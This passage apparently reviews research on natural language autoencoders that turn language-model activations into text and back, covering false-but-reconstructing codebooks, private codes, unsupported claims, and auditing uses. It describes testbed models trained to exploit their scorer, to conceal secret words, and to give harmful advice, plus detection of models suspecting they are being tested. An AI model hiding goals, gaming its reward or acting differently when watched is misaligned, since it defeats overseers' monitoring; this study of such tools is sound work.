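where $h$ is an activation, $z$ its description, $AV$ the verbalizer, $AR$ the reconstructor and $\bar h$ the average activation. The fraction of variance explained (FVE) is 1 for perfect reconstruction and 0 for a system that always guesses the average.

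Training has two stages:

1. In the warm start, Claude Opus 4.5 reads pieces of text and lists what a language model would be "thinking about" where each piece ends. The verbalizer learns to produce these lists from activations, and the reconstructor learns to recover the activations from the lists. This gives an FVE of about 0.3 to 0.4.
2. In joint training, reinforcement learning rewards the verbalizer for descriptions with small reconstruction errors, while the reconstructor learns from the same descriptions by ordinary regression. A penalty keeps the verbalizer's output close to the style of the warm start. The FVE rises to between 0.6 and 0.8.

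Nothing in the objective requires readable text. In some early runs without the warm start, the descriptions became garbled while the FVE kept rising.

The method has helped researchers find the causes of unexpected model behavior. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or other languages. Its NLA descriptions mentioned the language long before the answer began, which led Fraser-Taliente and colleagues to look for and find training examples with translated prompts and untranslated answers. In a separate test, developers trained a model to exploit known flaws in the system that scored its answers, and automated auditors had to work out why it behaved oddly. Auditors with an NLA could find the cause without access to the training data.

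Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also warn that the descriptions often contain false claims about the input text. They advise reading for themes, especially ones that recur over several tokens, instead of trusting individual claims. Because the verbalizer is a full language model, it might infer things that the activation does not contain.

### Eight false sentences that reconstruct perfectly

Suppose a model reads eight texts, each on a different topic, and the eight activations are at right angles to each other. The verbalizer and the reconstructor share this codebook:

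| Topic of the text | Description of its activation |
|---|---|
| Cooking | "The text is about football" |
| Football | "The text is about tax law" |
| Tax law | "The text is about chess" |
| Chess | "The text is about gardening" |
| Gardening | "The text is about sailing" |
| Sailing | "The text is about opera" |
| Opera | "The text is about geology" |
| Geology | "The text is about cooking" |

Given the sentence "The text is about football", the reconstructor returns the activation of the cooking text. The error is zero and the FVE is 1, but all eight descriptions are false. Perfect reconstruction requires only that different activations get different sentences, so all 40,320 ways of pairing the eight sentences with the eight activations allow it. Only one of these pairings makes every sentence true, and 14,833 make every sentence false.

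An outside reconstructor that read English normally would expose the codebook, because it would return the football activation for the cooking text. Its squared error would be 2 every time, compared with 7/8 for guessing the average, so the FVE would be 1 − 16/7, or about −1.3.

Paraphrasing might not expose a description that says "soccer" when the activation is about cooking. If the original reconstructor responds to meaning, "a passage on soccer" would still lead it to the cooking activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that paraphrasing descriptions, shuffling their points or translating them into French reduced the FVE only slightly. This is good evidence that little of the information depends on the exact wording, but it doesn't show that the descriptions are true in their ordinary meaning.

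The warm start makes a complete codebook unlikely, because the verbalizer begins with summaries that are mostly about the right text. But neither the reward nor the style penalty measures whether the descriptions stay true.

### Identifying an activation without describing it

Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that a description can contain enough information for the reconstructor to identify an activation without being right about what the activation does. In their hypothetical example, the first part of a description lists apologetic words that the activation responds to, such as "sorry", and the second part interprets the activation as the model's choice to break bad news gently. The first part may be enough for the reconstructor to identify the activation. If so, deleting the second part, or replacing it with the claim that the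 model is estimating the reader's social class, would lower the reconstruction score little or not at all.

Wording raises the score if it moves the reconstruction closer to the activation, whether or not the wording is true. That is enough for Šekrst and Geld's argument. In their conclusion, they go further and call the score "completely insensitive" to the second part, which is too strong, since they concede earlier that such wording can move the reconstruction.

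It helps to separate three things that a sentence may be true of. When a language model names the capital of the state that contains Dallas, for example, one could say any of the following:

| Claim | What it is about | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| "The question mentions Dallas" | The input text | Read the text |
| "The activation contains the information that the state is Texas" | The information in the activation | Try to recover it with a probe, a simple classifier trained on activations |
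| "The model uses Texas to get to Austin" | The computation | Change the information and see whether the answer changes |

Šekrst and Geld describe an experiment by Lindsey and colleagues that tested the third claim. When the researchers replaced the model's features for Texas with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

One of the three kinds of claim can be true while another is false. An activation may have lost a name that appears in the text, and it may contain information that the model never uses. Zhang and Turner (2026), in *How Robust Are Natural Language Autoencoders to Initialization?*, call claims "plausible" or "implausible" instead of true or false, because even a claim that doesn't fit the text might describe the underlying computation.

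### How closely trained systems resemble the codebook

The closest match comes from an artificial setting in Dingeto (2026), *Train the Model, Not the Reader*. Dingeto trained small models on stories and marketplace scenes made by filling in templates, so the correct value of every detail was known. To see whether the reconstruction depended on a claim, Dingeto changed that claim alone and measured the drop in the score:

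$$\Delta \tilde r(c) = \tilde r(z) - \tilde r(z_{\neg c})$$

Here $z_{\neg c}$ is the description with claim $c$ changed to a false alternative, and $\tilde r$ is 0 for chance-level reconstruction and 1 for perfect reconstruction. A claim counts as grounded if the drop in $\tilde r$ exceeds a threshold. Grounded claims can be false, and in the codebook all of them are.

In all five runs with standard training, the pair developed private codes, meaning false wording that the reconstruction depended on. One code used a detail from later in the text, which the activation could not have contained. When Dingeto replaced the reconstructor with one trained separately, the share of grounded claims in the coded positions fell from 0.53–0.89 to 0.08–0.23, while true claims stayed grounded. Standard training can therefore turn part of the text into a private code even when nobody rewards deception.

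A released NLA for the language model Qwen2.5-7B failed differently. Its descriptions scored 0.84 on the same scale, but only about 2% of 1,517 specific claims were grounded. Dingeto notes that the test detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. If it missed specific claims at the same rate, the true figure would still be only about 7.5%. The score held up under paraphrasing but fell sharply when Dingeto masked the content words. So the reconstruction relied on the general topic, and most of the details made no measurable difference. Probes also recovered specific facts about three times less accurately than the gist, which suggests that many of the details were not in the activation.

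Retrieval tests give more favorable results. *Cycle-Consistent Activation Oracles* (Chalnev, 2026) applies a very similar, independently developed method to the middle layer of Qwen3-8B. Chalnev turned 1,000 activations into descriptions and back, and for 95.7% of them, the activation nearest to the reconstruction was the original. The codebook would score 100% on this test. Chalnev says the result mostly confirms that the round trip works, not that the descriptions are good.

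Chalnev tested what a reader could learn from the descriptions by having GPT-5 use them to answer yes/no questions and comparing its accuracy with that of linear probes on the same activations.

| Question about the text | Probe | Description |
|---|---|---|
| Is the sentiment positive? | 88.5% | 72.5% |
| Which gender is the person in the biography? | 81.0% | 61.3% |
| Is the news story about sport? | 94.2% | 91.5% |
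| Is it in the past tense? | 97.5% | 94.5% |
| Is it singular or plural? | 96.2% | 88.5% |
| Which language is it in? | 99.5% | 50.7% |

Training on multilingual text raised the last figure to 78.5%. The comparison favours the probes, because they learn each question from labelled examples, while the verbalizer describes an activation without being given the questions. It still shows that the descriptions lose information. In an arithmetic test with two-digit answers, the descriptions never gave the exact answer in 50 attempts, although a probe recovered the answer's first digit from the activation every time.

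A description can be distinctive and still get the details wrong. In one of Chalnev's examples, Alice gives apples to Bob, but in the description, Sarah gives away marbles. A true claim can also mislead, because a verbalizer that can guess an arithmetic problem from the activation might work out the answer itself, and a reader would wrongly conclude that the model had already done so.

Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested identification and discrimination on the same descriptions, using a released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B. In each comparison, the winning description was the one from which the reconstructor produced an activation closer to the real one. The original description beat descriptions of other conversations in all 320 comparisons. But it won only 60.2% of the time against a copy of itself with one claim altered, such as "trademark" changed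 to "copyright". Chance is 50%, and with 35 conversations the standard error was 6.7 points. The altered descriptions identified their activation among 40 candidates 94.9% of the time, compared with 95.0% for the originals.

Denamganaï had to assume that the original descriptions were true, but many of their details may not have been, because released NLAs often produce unsupported claims. Some comparisons may therefore have been between two false claims, which would push the result towards 50% even if the reconstructor could distinguish true claims from false ones.

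### Unsupported details and a different reward

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training. They had expected it to fall, because deleting true claims from a description increased the reconstruction error more than deleting false ones. Šekrst and Geld explain the deletion result by arguing that true claims about the text tend to bring the reconstruction closer to the activation, as do false claims on a related topic. Deleting related false claims did increase the error more than deleting unrelated ones. Both trends were noisy, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call the reconstructor "only a weak per-claim verifier".

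Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, retrained NLAs for three open models and had a language model check each claim against the input text. As the FVE rose during training, so did an index that combines unsupported claims with writing defects, with correlations of 0.78, 0.96 and 0.90. Part of the rise comes from worse writing, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also saw, but unsupported claims increased as well. The two studies used different models and judges, which may explain why Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found a flat rate while Lek, Xia and colleagues found an increase.

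They trace one weakness of the training to the single guess that the reconstructor has to make. If $\mu(z)$ is the average of the activations that fit a description $z$, the smallest possible expected error is

$$\min_{\lVert u\rVert = 1} \mathbb{E}\bigl[\lVert h - u\rVert^2 \mid z\bigr] = 2 - 2\lVert\mu(z)\rVert$$

Suppose an activation is equally likely to point up, down, left or right. The average is zero, so the best expected error is 2. The correct description "horizontal" rules out half the possibilities, but left and right also average to zero, so the error is still 2 and the verbalizer receives no reward for the information.

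Their alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation along with the description and trains it to remove the noise. If the noisy copy lies between "right" and "up", the word "horizontal" shows that the original was "right". Over all noise levels, the reward for the description in this example is about log 2, or one bit, which matches the amount of information it gives the reader.

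The table shows the share of claims that the input text contradicted or did not support.

| Model | Released NLA | Retrained NLA | Flow-NLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.6% | 83.7% | 71.9% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 83.1% | 77.8% | 60.8% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | None tested | 81.3% | 72.8% |

Flow-NLA's descriptions were about as useful as the retrained NLAs' for classifying the text, with accuracy within one percentage point on each model, so the drop in unsupported claims is a real improvement. Most claims were still unsupported, but the percentages may be too high because the judge saw only the text up to the activation. It could therefore count a correct statement about what the model expected next as unsupported.

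The theory doesn't explain why unsupported claims fell. It shows that Flow-NLA rewards information that the old objective doesn't, but the codebook would also earn the highest possible reward under Flow-NLA, since each of its false sentences matches only one activation. Lek and colleagues acknowledge that the new reward doesn't guarantee that the text supports the claims.

Choosing a checkpoint by its reconstruction score is risky. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested whether NLAs could reveal hidden knowledge, show that a hint had misled a model, and detect a silent fabrication. Every score improved early in training, but some got worse when training continued. Their extensions, such as using activations from several layers and positions, improved the results and reduced false claims.

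### Training the model to be readable

Dingeto first tried rewarding the verbalizer for grounded claims. The reward went up, but mainly because the verbalizer restructured its sentences, and an independent check found no more grounded claims than before. Dingeto then changed the model under study. The method, RECAP, adds simple predictors to a layer while the model trains, and minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}}(\theta) + w\,\mathcal{L}_{\phi}(h(\theta), y)$$

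The first term is the usual language-modelling loss. The second is the predictors' error in reading chosen facts $y$ from the activation $h$, and $w$ sets its weight. Minimizing this error favours activations that keep those facts in a form that a linear probe can read.

In the artificial setting, new probes then recovered the chosen facts perfectly, new verbalizers stated them correctly almost every time, and the private codes disappeared. The language-modelling loss rose by only 0.001.

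The results were weaker on Pythia-160M, a small real language model. Dingeto chose 64 words and tested whether new probes could detect each one's appearance in the recent text. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the probes scored 0.97–0.99, compared with 0.77–0.80 without RECAP. The increase in loss was too small to distinguish from zero with 64 words, but it was 0.14–0.20 with 512. When a new verbalizer named a word, it was right 44–46% of the time, compared with about 6% without RECAP. The probes were therefore much more reliable than the verbalizer's text. They could also be used to check that text, ranking its true claims above its false ones with a score of 0.96.

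RECAP covers only facts chosen in advance, and developers have to build it into training. It also addresses only the second kind of claim, about what an activation contains. Replacing the activations that held the chosen facts barely changed Pythia's behaviour, so a probe can detect a fact even if the model hardly uses it.

### Fine-tuned models and differences between activations

Training an NLA takes a lot of compute, so it would help if an NLA trained on one model also worked on its fine-tuned versions. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, using four models, each with 20 versions fine-tuned to conceal a secret word. The table gives the average change in FVE from the original model.

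| Model | Neutral prompts | Prompts related to the secret |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | +0.091 | +0.101 |
| Gemma-3-12B | +0.045 | −0.019 |
| Gemma-3-27B | +0.048 | −0.045 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.075 | −0.309 |

Transfer worked well on lightly fine-tuned models, except for Llama. It failed completely on Qwen2.5-Coder, a version of Qwen trained on trillions of additional tokens. These scores measure reconstruction, so they cannot show whether the descriptions of the fine-tuned models are true.

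The secret words provide a better test because they never appeared in the prompts, so the verbalizer couldn't have found them in the input text. Blasi Núñez and colleagues subtracted the original model's activation from the fine-tuned model's activation for the same prompt and gave the difference to the verbalizer. It named the secret word for most of the fine-tuned models. It often worked best at positions before the user's message, where the activation is the same whatever the user writes. A few successes are weak evidence, because the verbalizer's output included "book" for nearly every model, whatever the secret word was.

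Activation differences are off-distribution for a verbalizer trained on whole activations. Further training on differences, with a bonus for naming the right word, raised the share of descriptions that named a held-out model's secret from 9.2% to 35.8% for Qwen, but only from 5.9% to 10.0% for Gemma-3-12B. Unlike reconstruction alone, the bonus involves comparing the text with a known answer.

NLAs did less well when the change was a broad tendency instead of a word. An automated agent had to work out what had changed in three versions of Qwen that had learned to give harmful advice. On a scale from 1 to 5, it averaged 2.67 with NLA descriptions, 3.18 with activation oracles (models trained to answer questions about activations), and 3.55 with a method that needs no training. It scored 1.80 with no access to activations. The NLA descriptions usually opened with the genre of the text, and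 the agent tended to treat this as the main finding.

### Testing claims about the computation

Testing a claim about what a model does with an activation requires an intervention, and NLAs make one fairly easy. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, which ended in "grab it". The description of the activation at the end of that line suggested that the model planned to rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers changed the description to be about a mouse, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two results to the model's activation. About half the time, the couplet then ended with "mouse" or "house", consistent with the edit.

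This check would expose the codebook. Changing "football" to "chess" in the description of the cooking text would add the difference between the tax-law and cooking activations. The model would then move towards tax law, which would clearly not match the edited sentence.

The results of an intervention can still fit more than one interpretation of an activation. In another experiment, the model's instructions indicated that even numbers would earn a reward, and a user asked for an odd number. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the activation's description made odd answers much more common. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that the description captured the model's belief about the situation. Šekrst and Geld reply that the activation might equally represent the instructions or be a disposition towards certain outputs, since each would respond to the change in the same way.

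The same dispute matters more when researchers use NLAs to detect whether a model suspects it is being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues sampled 50 tokens from each response and counted the response as aware if the description for any of them referred to a test. More than 5% of responses counted as aware on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those 10 the model never mentioned a test. In ordinary coding sessions, 4% did. The measure rose when they steered the model towards awareness and tended to fall when they made the prompts more realistic.

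These results are good evidence that something in the activations distinguishes tests from normal use. But Šekrst and Geld point out that an activation that only encoded how artificial a prompt looked would produce the same pattern. They recommend reporting claims about what an activation does separately from the text that identifies it, and marking those claims as hypotheses until an intervention has tested them. For an audit, that would mean finding an intervention whose predicted effect depends on whether the activation encodes the model's belief that it is being tested or only how artificial the prompt looks.
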